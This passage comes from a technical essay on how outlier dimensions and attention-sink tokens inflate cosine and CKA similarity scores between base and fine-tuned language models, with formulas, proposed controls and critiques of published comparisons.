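| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

At layer 11 of XLNet, the cosine similarity between two random tokens averages 0.981, and one of the 768 coordinates accounts for almost all of it. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the average is 0.130, and the top coordinate accounts for about 3% of it.

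The two tests can disagree because a coordinate can distort the cosine in two ways. If the coordinate is large and nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine. This raises the average cosine, but differences between pairs still depend on the other coordinates. If the coordinate has a mean near zero and a very large variance, it barely changes the average but largely determines which pairs appear similar.

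In GPT-2's final layer, the top coordinate supplies 76% of the average cosine similarity, but without it, the other coordinates still explain 82% of the variation in similarity. Removing the next two coordinates as well lowers that figure to 23%, although those two supply only 21% of the average. In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate both raises the average and drives the variation.

*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) states that outlier dimensions necessarily increase anisotropy because they shift all vectors in one direction. That is true of outlier dimensions with a large mean, but not of those whose values vary around zero.

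In a comparison of base and chat models, too, a shared component that is equally strong on every token pushes the matched-token cosines towards one but keeps them in order. If its strength varies between tokens, the order can change. A token with $R = 99$ and unrelated remainders has a cosine of 0.99, while a token with $R = 9$ and closely aligned remainders ($r = 0.8$) has a cosine of only 0.98. The order of layers can change in the same way, so a plot of cosine by layer may partly show where the large values are strongest.

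A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without having much effect on the model's predictions. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet changed the predictions little, though later work found larger effects in several newer models.

### Larger models

The models in that study are small and old by current standards, but outlier dimensions also occur in larger ones. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the top 1% of all magnitudes in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates. None of the models had massive activations in that layer, but a comparison of base and chat models there would still include the outlier dimensions.

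The outlier dimensions in Llama-3-8B are probably less dominant than the one in XLNet. The 12 outliers were on average 11.9 standard deviations above the mean magnitude. If the mean and standard deviation of the magnitudes are about equal, these dimensions hold roughly a quarter of the vector's squared length, which corresponds to an $R$ of about 0.3. In XLNet, the mean cosine of 0.981 corresponds to an $R$ of about 52 if the remaining dimensions of random tokens are unrelated.

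The average cosine similarity between vectors from different prompts can differ greatly between models of similar size. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured it using the last token's vector from each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The average was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it varied little across layers. If the remainders are unrelated, these averages correspond to $R = 0.25$ and $R = 4$.

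*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) also found that model size does not determine whether a model has this problem. The study scored the similarity of sentence pairs with 19 models and compared the scores with the datasets' labels. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, comparing the coordinates' rank order instead of their values improved the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. In the other ten, even the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001. Qwen2.5-7B, in the first group, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, in the second, both have seven billion parameters. The best alternative gained 0.067 for Qwen2.5-7B but 0.004 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which was trained specifically to produce useful cosines.

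The share of variance held by one coordinate is easy to compute for a base and chat pair, but it can miss a large constant value, which has no variance but still raises every cosine.

### Pooling with a sink token

Pooling lets a single token dominate the comparison. Suppose a text has one sink token of length 1,000 and 99 other tokens of length 10. The sink token's vector is the same in the base and chat models, while the other tokens' vectors are unrelated to one another and to their counterparts in the other model. The 99 unrelated vectors add up to a length of about $10\sqrt{99} \approx 99.5$, so

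$$R \approx \frac{1000^2}{99 \times 10^2} \approx 101, \qquad \cos \approx \frac{101}{102} \approx 0.99.$$

The pooled vectors look almost identical, although the two models' activations agree at only one token in a hundred. Computing the cosine at each token and then averaging would give 0.01.

A ratio of 100 to 1 is not extreme, since in LLaMA2-7B the first token's vector would be about 240 times as long as a vector whose coordinates are all around 0.2. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the first token's vector has a large norm, but that its keys and values are much smaller than those of other tokens. Pooling therefore gives the most weight to a token that contributes relatively little through attention.

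The first token's vector also depends very little on the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens at the first position in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The average between tokens at other positions was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports this problem in comparisons of concepts within a model. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random ones, so the study excluded the first position in its decoder-only models. It reports that this was necessary for Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. The inputs were short, which makes the effect stronger. With three ordinary token vectors of length 10 and a sink token vector of length 1,000, the formula gives a cosine of 0.9997.

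Longer texts dilute the sink token only slowly, because the norm of a sum of unrelated vectors grows with the square root of their number. In the example, the pooled cosine would fall to 0.5 only with 10,000 ordinary tokens.

Even without the first token, pooling amplifies anything that ordinary tokens have in common. If $T$ tokens share a component and their remainders are unrelated, summing them multiplies the squared length of the shared component by $T^2$ but that of the remainders by only $T$. Pooling thus multiplies $R$ by $T$. Over 100 tokens, an $R$ of 0.25 becomes 25, giving a pooled cosine of 0.96 with no agreement between the remainders. Tokens in a real text are related to one another, so the actual increase should be smaller. Still, at layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, Cárdenas Piepereit measured a baseline similarity of 0.805 even without the first token, higher than the 0.689 for pairs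 of synonyms.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the matched-token cosines limits the effect of a sink token, because it counts as only one token among many. The sink token would make much difference to the average only in very short texts, such as a single word or a brief instruction.

A cosine near one between two models at the sink token is weak evidence that they process text alike, because that token's vector hardly changes from layer to layer. *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) found that in Mistral-7B, the token's normalized vectors had a cosine close to one even between distant layers, unlike those of an ordinary token.

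Averaging offers no such protection against an outlier dimension or a long mean vector. The shared component is then present on every token, and if $R$ is about the same throughout, the average is

$$S = \frac{R + \bar r}{R + 1},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average cosine between the remainders. The number of tokens does not appear, so adding more text does not help. With $R = 24$, the average is 0.96 for unrelated remainders whether the corpus has a hundred tokens or a million.

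A high average over long texts, such as Chopra's, is therefore unlikely to come from the first token alone. If the average is inflated, the cause is more likely something that most tokens share.

### A control with mismatched tokens

A simple control that can reveal much of this inflation is to compare the base model's vector for one token with the chat model's vector for a different token from an unrelated text. The average cosine over many such pairs is the *mismatched-token cosine*, $M$. These vectors should have little in common except the shared component, so a high $M$ means that any pair of tokens would get much of the score found when both models' vectors are for the same token.

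If the remainders of different tokens are unrelated and $R$ is similar on all tokens, then $M = R/(R+1)$. Combining this with the formula for $S$ gives an estimate of the agreement between the remainders:

$$\bar r \approx \frac{S - M}{1 - M}.$$

For a matched-token cosine of 0.96, the estimate depends heavily on $M$.

| Mismatched-token cosine $M$ | Estimated agreement of the remainders |
|---|---|
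| 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |

Schulte and Rügamer's averages of 0.2 and 0.8 each come from a single model, but they are a rough guide. If a base and chat pair of Llama-3.1-8B had an $M$ of about 0.2, a score of 0.96 would almost entirely reflect real similarity. If a pair had an $M$ of 0.8, like Pythia's, the same score would hide a noticeable change.

Random vectors are an inadequate baseline for the score because almost any base and chat pair would look very similar by comparison. According to *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), 99.9% of random vector pairs with about 8,000 dimensions have a cosine within 0.036 of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that average cosines inside real transformers are far higher than chance would produce.

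The control fails in two cases. The first is a large coordinate whose sign varies across tokens. If it is +100 on half the tokens and −100 on the rest, and the two models agree on the sign, it pushes every matched cosine towards one. Mismatched pairs agree in sign only half the time, so their cosines average about zero and $M$ does not reveal the problem. The standard deviation would reveal it, because the individual cosines would be near 1 or −1, so it should be reported along with the mean. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports both for a related question, comparing what neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream on different tokens. The mean cosine was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, which is about twice what random vectors of that width would give but far too small for one coordinate to be dominating the comparison.

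$M$ also largely misses sink tokens, because randomly chosen pairs seldom match one sink token with another. First tokens need a separate control that pairs the base model's first token in one text with the chat model's first token in another. Many models start every text with the same special token, whose vector within each model is then identical in every text. The matched and mismatched cosines at that position are therefore equal, and comparing them cannot show whether the two models represent the texts in the same way.

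## How they push CKA towards one, and when they pull it down

A constant vector shared by every token can bring a matched-token cosine close to one. It has no effect on CKA, which subtracts each coordinate's mean before the comparison. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) includes this step in its definition of alignment, unlike an earlier measure. Large values therefore inflate CKA only if they vary between inputs.

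A coordinate with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 can dominate every cosine, but CKA subtracts the mean, so the coordinate counts no more than any other with a standard deviation of 1. A coordinate that swings between +100 and −100 has a mean of zero, so centering doesn't shrink it. Centering also leaves massive activations almost unchanged, because they occur on so few tokens that they hardly shift the mean.

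### Each direction counts by the square of its variance

To see how much a varying coordinate matters, it helps to split each model's activations into principal components. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, write linear CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

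Here $\lambda_i$ and the unit vector $u_i$ are the $i$-th eigenvalue and eigenvector of the base model's centered table $XX^{\top}$. The eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along the $i$-th principal component, and the entries of $u_i$ show where each input falls along that component. For the chat model, the corresponding eigenvalues and eigenvectors are $\mu_j$ and $v_j$.

The factor $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is the squared correlation between two components across inputs. It depends on how similarly the components arrange the inputs, not on their directions in the residual stream. Because the formula multiplies the two components' variances, a component that both models share is weighted by the square of its variance.

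Suppose both models share one direction with variance 100. Each model also has 100 directions with variance 1, which are unrelated to anything in the other model. Half of each model's variance is then unshared, but the squares are 10,000 for the shared direction and only 100 for all the others together:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 100\times 1^2} \approx 0.990.$$

If the shared coordinate is +10 or −10 on every token, the matched-token cosine for the same activations is about 0.5, which describes the overlap much better.

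CKA drops even less when a single small direction changes. If fine-tuning scrambled only one of the 100 small directions, CKA would still be 0.9999, even though a probe that used that direction would fall to chance.

More generally, if the shared direction has a fraction $p$ of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over $m$ unshared directions, the CKA score is $p^2/(p^2 + (1-p)^2/m)$. This assumes many inputs, because with few, unrelated directions correlate by chance.

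| Variance in the shared direction | Rest over 10 directions | Rest over 100 directions | Rest over 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

A shared direction with only a tenth of the variance can thus produce a score of 0.93.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with very large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B with values of around 8,000, needed only one or two components to explain 50 to 90% of the variance there. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, whose largest activations were only 30 to 40, needed hundreds of components. Llama-3-8B does have massive activations on its first token, so the sample presumably left that token out. How concentrated a model's variance looks may therefore depend on which tokens the sample includes.

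### Deleting the small directions

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a representation can be removed before CKA detects the change. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and compared the result with the original. A change counted as detectable if the CKA difference was larger than that between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

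CKA crossed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

This threshold is lenient for comparing a base model with its chat version. Smaller deletions can also lower CKA, but by less than a change of seed does. Because the base and chat models start from the same weights, a much smaller drop could already be meaningful.

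Two other papers report similar results. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and put CKA's threshold at 99% of components. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reduced a set of language representations to their top 300 components, and CKA between the reduced and original representations was still 0.993.

Part of the problem appears to be that CKA squares the variances. Ding and colleagues also tried the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto the other. It registered the deletions in BERT at about 85% of components, when the probe was at 70%. This measure weights a shared direction by its variance, not its variance squared, so the example that scores 0.990 on CKA would have a similarity of about 0.5.

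On a different test, CKA was better than Procrustes at identifying corresponding layers in BERT models with different seeds, so its emphasis on large directions has some benefit.

### One sink token among many tokens

A single sink token can create a dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a matrix with one very long row must have one dominant singular value. (For a centered matrix, the squared singular values are the $\lambda_i$ above.)

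The largest squared singular value of $X$ is the maximum of $\sum_i (x_i\cdot w)^2$ over all unit vectors $w$. If $w$ points along the long row $x_0$, this sum is at least $\lVert x_0\rVert^2$. So if the squared length of $x_0$ is $c$ times the combined squared length of the other rows, the first component has at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues state the result for uncentered activations, but it holds for any matrix, including a centered one. Centering hardly changes a single long row, because the row contributes only $1/n$ of its length to the mean of $n$ rows.

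Combining this with the eigenvalue form gives a lower bound on CKA. If the same token is the long row in both models, and the ordinary tokens are roughly perpendicular to it, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} \gtrsim \frac{c^2}{c^2+1}.$$

If one row has length 1,000 and the other 200 rows have length 10, $c$ is $1{,}000{,}000/20{,}000 = 50$, and CKA is at least 0.9996. The two models could arrange the 200 ordinary tokens in completely different ways without lowering CKA below that.

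CKA only compares patterns across inputs, so the sink token's vector can raise the score even if it points in different directions in the two models. The dominant pattern here is that one token lies far from all the rest. Two models with nothing in common except a sink on the first token would score close to one.

In LLaMA2-7B, the effect should extend to long texts. With activations of about 2,600 and 1,500 on the first token and around 0.2 elsewhere, $c$ is still about 13 for a text of 4,096 tokens, so CKA is above 0.99. Adding more texts does not weaken the effect if each has its own first token, because the proportion of sink tokens stays the same.

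Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the theorem on real activations. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the largest singular value was approximately equal to both the first token's length and the length of the whole matrix, so nearly everything lay along one direction. They also removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within twice that of the others, instead of growing to about 100 times their length. An entropy measure of how evenly the matrix spreads over its directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it normally drops to 0.02. Each measurement comes from a single model, so the consequence for base and chat pairs is an inference from the formula.

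### Tokens or texts as rows

The bound applies when the rows of the matrix are tokens. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), for instance, uses input tokens as rows to compare one model's activations under two sets of instructions. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) uses every token except padding as a row, but at the last layer, where models have usually cancelled their massive activations.

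With one row per text, the effect on CKA depends on how the researcher makes the row. If the row is the last token's vector, it leaves out the first token's vector. If the row is the average over all tokens, the sink token adds nearly the same vector to every row, and centering removes that vector when the texts are equally long.

Differences in text length inflate CKA again when activations are averaged over tokens. A sink token with norm 1,000 adds 20 to the average over 50 tokens but only 5 to the average over 200. If the other tokens have norm 10 and point in unrelated directions, together they add only about 1.4 and 0.7. The direction of greatest variance would then mostly reflect text length, which is the same for both models.

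The choice of rows may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found an average CKA of only 0.24 between unrelated language models. Each of their rows represented a text. If they had used individual tokens instead and included the first one, the score could have been near one.

### A precedent in image networks

Dominant inputs first attracted attention in image classifiers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets of various widths and depths, mainly on small photographs, and computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network. In the larger networks, long runs of consecutive layers were almost identical by this measure and appeared as bright blocks on a heatmap. The first principal component explained most of the variance in those layers. Removing that component made the blocks nearly disappear.

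Their follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced that component to a small group of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background, and had unusually long activation vectors. A solid blue image made from the corner pixel of one of them produced even larger activations.

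Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three training runs of one network, and in one of those runs removing 1% was enough. The layers' apparent similarity therefore came from a minority of the inputs.

The dominant images varied with the random seed. One network responded to blue backgrounds and another, with the same architecture, to white ones, so the blocks of separately trained networks had little similarity to each other. But a chat model inherits its sink tokens from the base model, so comparing the two should be more like comparing two layers inside the same block.

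### Large values that only one model has

Large values lower CKA when only one of the two representations has them. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026), CKA fell almost to zero after a change to 2% of the data. In one test, Soares and colleagues took 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, moved 20 of them farther and farther in random directions, and compared the result with the original set. CKA fell in the same way when they used 10,000 activation vectors from an image model.

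The eigenvalue form explains this. Once the 20 points are far enough away, they account for nearly all the variance in the altered set, but they don't stand out in the original. For the random points, the formula gives a CKA limit of about 0.03, even though 98% of the points have not moved.

Such a shift need not affect what a network does. Murphy and colleagues describe work by Davari and colleagues (2022), who found that they could change CKA at will by translating a subset of the inputs, without changing the network's behaviour. A translation adds the same vector to every input in the subset. If that vector is perpendicular to the directions that the next layer uses, adding it changes the distance between the subset and the other inputs without changing the output.

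Noise can also lower CKA. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider two networks that carry the same $k$ meaningful dimensions, but the second also has strong random activity in many other dimensions. They show that CKA over $P$ inputs falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. With 10 meaningful dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. A linear map could still recover the first network's activations perfectly from the second's.

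In a chat model, the most likely cause of a drop is new sink tokens, like those that Anand and colleagues found after fine-tuning on speech. Suppose the base and chat models share $k$ sink tokens and the chat model has $l$ additional ones, all of the same length and direction. If sinks make up a small part of the sample and dominate everything else, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{k}{k+l}.$$

Adding one sink beyond the first token would lower the score from about 1 to 0.5, and adding three would lower it to 0.25, even if every other token kept the same vector. Changing the size of the existing sinks would have almost no effect, because CKA ignores overall scale.

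Including chat template markers in the sample could cause such a drop. Large values that the two models don't share might also explain why probes still worked in some layers of Laubrock's Gemma 3 models where CKA was as low as 0.42, but the CKA scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Too few inputs

The small-sample bias that Murphy and colleagues demonstrated with random matrices arises even without large values, because unrelated vectors in many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. Any two tables of inner products between such vectors look alike, because each has large numbers on its diagonal, where an input is paired with itself, and small numbers everywhere else.

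Soares and colleagues tested independent random points and got scores across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on the number of points and dimensions. They also cite Cloos and colleagues, who found that similarity measures have no consistent threshold for a good score.

A shuffled control can reveal the bias in real data. Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of ResNet-18 with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. Assigning the scans to the wrong images lowered standard CKA only slightly. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to language models' representations, or shuffling them, increased standard CKA.

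Using more inputs reduces the problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images in a comparison of vision models. The number of inputs needed depends on how many directions the activations actually use. For random data with $P = 4{,}096$ equally important dimensions and $N = 10{,}000$ inputs, the approximation $P/(P+N+1)$ still gives a CKA of 0.29.

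The usual remedy is the debiased estimator, which ignores each input's similarity to itself. It starts from the table of inner products, sets the diagonal to zero, and then adjusts every other entry $a_{ij}$:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}.$$

This is ordinary centering, except that the divisors are adjusted for the missing diagonal, which stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two adjusted tables and can be slightly negative. In Murphy and colleagues' comparison, it was about zero for the shuffled scans and positive for correctly matched scans from early visual areas.

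### Why debiasing can remove one sink token but not several

Debiasing does not remove the inflation caused by a shared outlier dimension. A coordinate that varies between large positive and negative values affects the inner products between different tokens, which the debiased estimator keeps. In the example with one direction of variance 100, the debiased CKA is still 0.990.

By contrast, the estimator can remove a lone sink token's influence entirely. In the sample with one token of length 1,000 and 200 of length 10, the sink's inner product with itself is 1,000,000. If the ordinary tokens are perpendicular to the sink, their inner products with it are zero, so its only influence comes from that one diagonal entry, which the estimator deletes. The same is true if every ordinary token has an equal overlap with the sink, because adjusting for row and column means removes a constant overlap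 exactly.

In practice, some influence is likely to remain, because ordinary tokens vary a little along the sink's direction. A vector of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions has typical coordinates of about 0.16. If ordinary tokens vary by that much along the sink's direction, their inner products with the sink vary by about 160. Inner products between two ordinary tokens are typically about 10 if their variance is spread over 100 directions. The sink's row and column would still hold about 70% of the table's sum of squares. The sink would no longer guarantee a high score, but the score would mostly measure whether the two models agree along a single direction.

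Debiased CKA fails when there are two sink tokens. Their vectors are nearly identical, so their inner product with each other is also about 1,000,000, while inner products between ordinary tokens cannot exceed 100. Debiasing removes only the diagonal entries, so this large off-diagonal entry remains. If both models have the same two sinks, debiased CKA stays above 0.999 however differently they represent the other 200 tokens.

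A sample of tokens can easily contain two sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, a single text can have one on the first token and another on the first period or newline, and a sample drawn from many texts may include the first token of each.

Results from image networks support this reasoning. Both studies by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used an estimator that zeroes the diagonal, on batches of 256 images, and the blocks still appeared. If 1 to 10% of the images are dominant, a batch contains roughly 3 to 26 of them. Their vectors point in similar directions, so the large inner products between them remain after the diagonal is zeroed.

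Debiasing can also make a drop in CKA larger. If the base model has one sink and the chat model has the same one plus another, standard CKA is about 0.5. The debiased score should be close to zero, because the chat model's table keeps a huge entry for the pair of sinks and the base model's table has no comparable entry.

When the sample includes sink tokens, a shuffled control can mislead. Shuffling all of one model's tokens separates each sink from its counterpart in the other model, so CKA falls and the original score looks like evidence of real similarity. Shuffling only the ordinary tokens and leaving the sinks in place is more informative. Soares and colleagues show that when two groups of points are very far apart, CKA tends to one even after the points within a group are shuffled. If the score for a base and chat pair barely changes under this shuffle, it reflects the distance between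 sinks and ordinary tokens and contains almost no information about how the two models represent the text.

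## Near-perfect scores reported for fine-tuned models, and what they leave out

Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning often report similarity scores above 0.95. No published study appears to have recomputed the score for a base and chat pair after removing outlier dimensions or sink tokens. Readers therefore have to judge from each study's design how much of its score could come from these large values.

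### CKA between Llama-2-7B and its derivatives

Zhang and colleagues developed REEF to detect whether one model derives from another. To test it, they compared Llama-2-7B with a range of other models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. CKA between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it averaged 0.9930 at matching layers, while CKA with unrelated models averaged 0.2361 over all pairs of layers.

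Most of their later comparisons use layer 18 alone, where the score barely depends on the amount of further training.

| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Tokens of further training | CKA at layer 18 | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9999 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.9999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.7033 |
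| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.7833 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.6367 |

Llemma was further trained on 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as were used to pretrain Llama-2-7B, yet it scores slightly higher than the model trained on only 5 million. Output similarity does fall for the three most heavily trained models, but part of that drop may come from new vocabulary, because the output measure is sensitive to it.

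REEF also works on severely damaged models. When Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90% of Llama-2-7B's parameters without retraining it, CKA still identified the source, although the heavily pruned models had very high perplexity. This robustness is useful for testing whether one model derives from another, but it is a serious weakness in a measure of how much a model has changed.

### What could raise these scores

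Zhang and colleagues do not specify how they turned each text into one vector, which determines whether a sink token could affect the comparison. Two papers that reproduce their method, *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), use the last token's vector. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, the first token's massive activations were not part of the comparison.

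Most language models have large values of some kind, yet unrelated models score low, so large values alone do not guarantee a high CKA. Small-sample bias can't produce 0.99 here either, because it would raise the unrelated models' scores too. Those scores fell as the sample grew from 10 to 1,000 texts and settled below 0.2, while the derived models' scores stayed close to one.

But unrelated models are a weak control for inherited values. An outlier dimension in Llama-2-7B probably rises and falls across texts in the same way as the corresponding dimension in its chat version, but it need not do so in the same way as one in Mistral-7B. Nguyen and colleagues' separately trained image networks likewise had different dominant images.

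One of the reported averages does hint at a dominant direction. The derived models' CKA still averages 0.9585 over all 32 × 32 pairs of layers, so pairs at different depths must average about 0.957. The classifiers in the same paper show less agreement between depths. A linear classifier trained to separate true from false answers at layer 18 of Llama-2-7B was 80.0% accurate at that layer and 67.2% accurate at layer 30. A classifier trained at layer 30 reached 74.5% there. The layers evidently share a good deal, but less than a CKA of 0.957 would suggest. This pattern would appear if an early layer added a large component that later layers left in place.

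In Llama-2-7B, that component could come from the massive activations on the first period or newline of a text. If a few of the 200 texts end in their first period, their last tokens are sink tokens, and those few rows could bring CKA close to one at most depths. Unrelated models with sinks only on the first token would still score low on the same texts. Most of the last tokens can't be sinks, or the classifiers would have had little information to use. Measuring the lengths of the 200 vectors would confirm or refute this conjecture.

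### Other models and other texts

Scores are lower in other model families. Zhang and colleagues report 0.9411 between Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, and 0.9344 between Mistral-7B and its mathematics version, Mathstral. *Beyond QA Matching* reports only 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version, using the same kind of data and a layer at about the same depth. Base and chat pairs evidently do not always have near-perfect scores.

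How well the scores separate related models from unrelated ones also varies. When *Beyond QA Matching* used REEF to rank a list of candidate models, the true source came first in 15 of 22 cases. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compared the base and instruct versions of seven model families and found that some unrelated models scored as high as related ones, a problem that debiased CKA reduced but did not eliminate.

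The scores depend heavily on the texts used to compare the models. On TruthfulQA, *SELF* (2025) found scores of 0.19 to 0.24 between Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models. This agrees with the original result, but *SELF* warns that the choice of dataset can cause severe false positives. In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, the gap between derived and unrelated models is about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. If the derived models scored close to one on ToxiGen, the unrelated ones must have scored around 0.5.

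Separately trained models can reach scores that usually indicate common ancestry. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared four base models from different families on problems of varying difficulty. CKA averaged 0.962 on the 173 problems that no model solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all four solved. Small-sample bias doesn't explain the difference, since it would raise the score on the smaller set. The paper also reports an average of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a score well above that of unrelated trained models may still be unremarkable for networks of that design.

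### Activations and SAE features

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 on held-out examples. The matched-token cosine never fell below 0.960, but the cosine between SAE features fell much further, particularly at layer 22. The last column below is the features' distance from one divided by the activations' distance from one.

| Task | Activations | SAE features | Ratio of distances |
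|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (language inference) | 0.960 | 0.557 | 11 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 0.968 | 0.708 | 9 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 0.980 | 0.707 | 15 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 | 5 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the representation that the ordinary cosine misses. This may be right, but a large component shared by both models' activations could also produce the gap between the ordinary cosine of 0.960 and the feature cosine of 0.557. Before computing the features, the SAE subtracts a learned bias vector from each activation. This vector is usually close to the average activation, so the feature comparison leaves out much of what all tokens have in common. If the feature cosine fairly estimated how similar the activations are without the shared component, a shared component with about ten times the squared length of the remainder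 would explain the gap. The study did not remove outlier dimensions, so this remains possible.

Another possible cause is the SAE's threshold. It sets a feature to zero whenever its strength is below a learned cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, a feature that weakens from 1.02 to 0.98 is set to zero. If many features are close to their cutoffs, a small and unimportant change in the activations could switch enough of them on or off to lower the cosine considerably.

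The training curves provide some evidence on this. For small changes in the activations, the number of features that cross their cutoffs should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the change, while the activation cosine's distance from one grows with the square of that length. On WildJailbreak, the activation cosine's distance from one rose by 25% between the first 400 training examples and the full 2,000. If cutoffs explained the whole gap, the feature cosine's distance should have risen by about 12%, but it rose by 23%. On MultiNLI, it should have risen by about 17%, but it rose by 70%.

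Cutoffs are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although the estimate assumes that fine-tuning keeps moving the activations in similar directions. If a shared component kept the same relative size, both distances would grow at the same rate. They grew at similar rates on WildJailbreak (25% and 23%) but not on MultiNLI (38% and 70%). On MultiNLI, at least, the features that the SAE detects seem to have changed more as training went on than the activations as a whole.

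Two controls would separate the explanations more directly:

- Add random noise to the original model's activations until their cosine with the unaltered ones is 0.96, and then compute the SAE features. If the feature cosine also falls to about 0.56, the cutoffs are enough to explain the gap.
- Subtract the mean activation, drop the outlier dimensions and recompute the ordinary cosine. If it falls to about 0.56, a shared large component was hiding the change.

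If neither cosine falls much, Chopra's interpretation becomes considerably stronger. The study perturbed the activations along the main directions of change and counted how many features switched on or off, but it compared those directions only with one another, not with random ones.

The difference between the fine-tuned and original activations may also include large values. Chopra subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones and looked for the directions in which the difference varied most across tokens. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of that variance, depending on the task. This direction could be a meaningful feature or a slight change in a few massive activations. A 1% change in a value of 2,500 is 25, while an ordinary token's entire vector in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 13. Gemma 3 1B may have smaller values, so one would have to check which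 coordinates and tokens contribute to the direction.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the full change from base to chat model, because it started with an instruction-tuned model and fine-tuned it on at most 2,000 examples per task.

### Nearest neighbours on web text and on instructions

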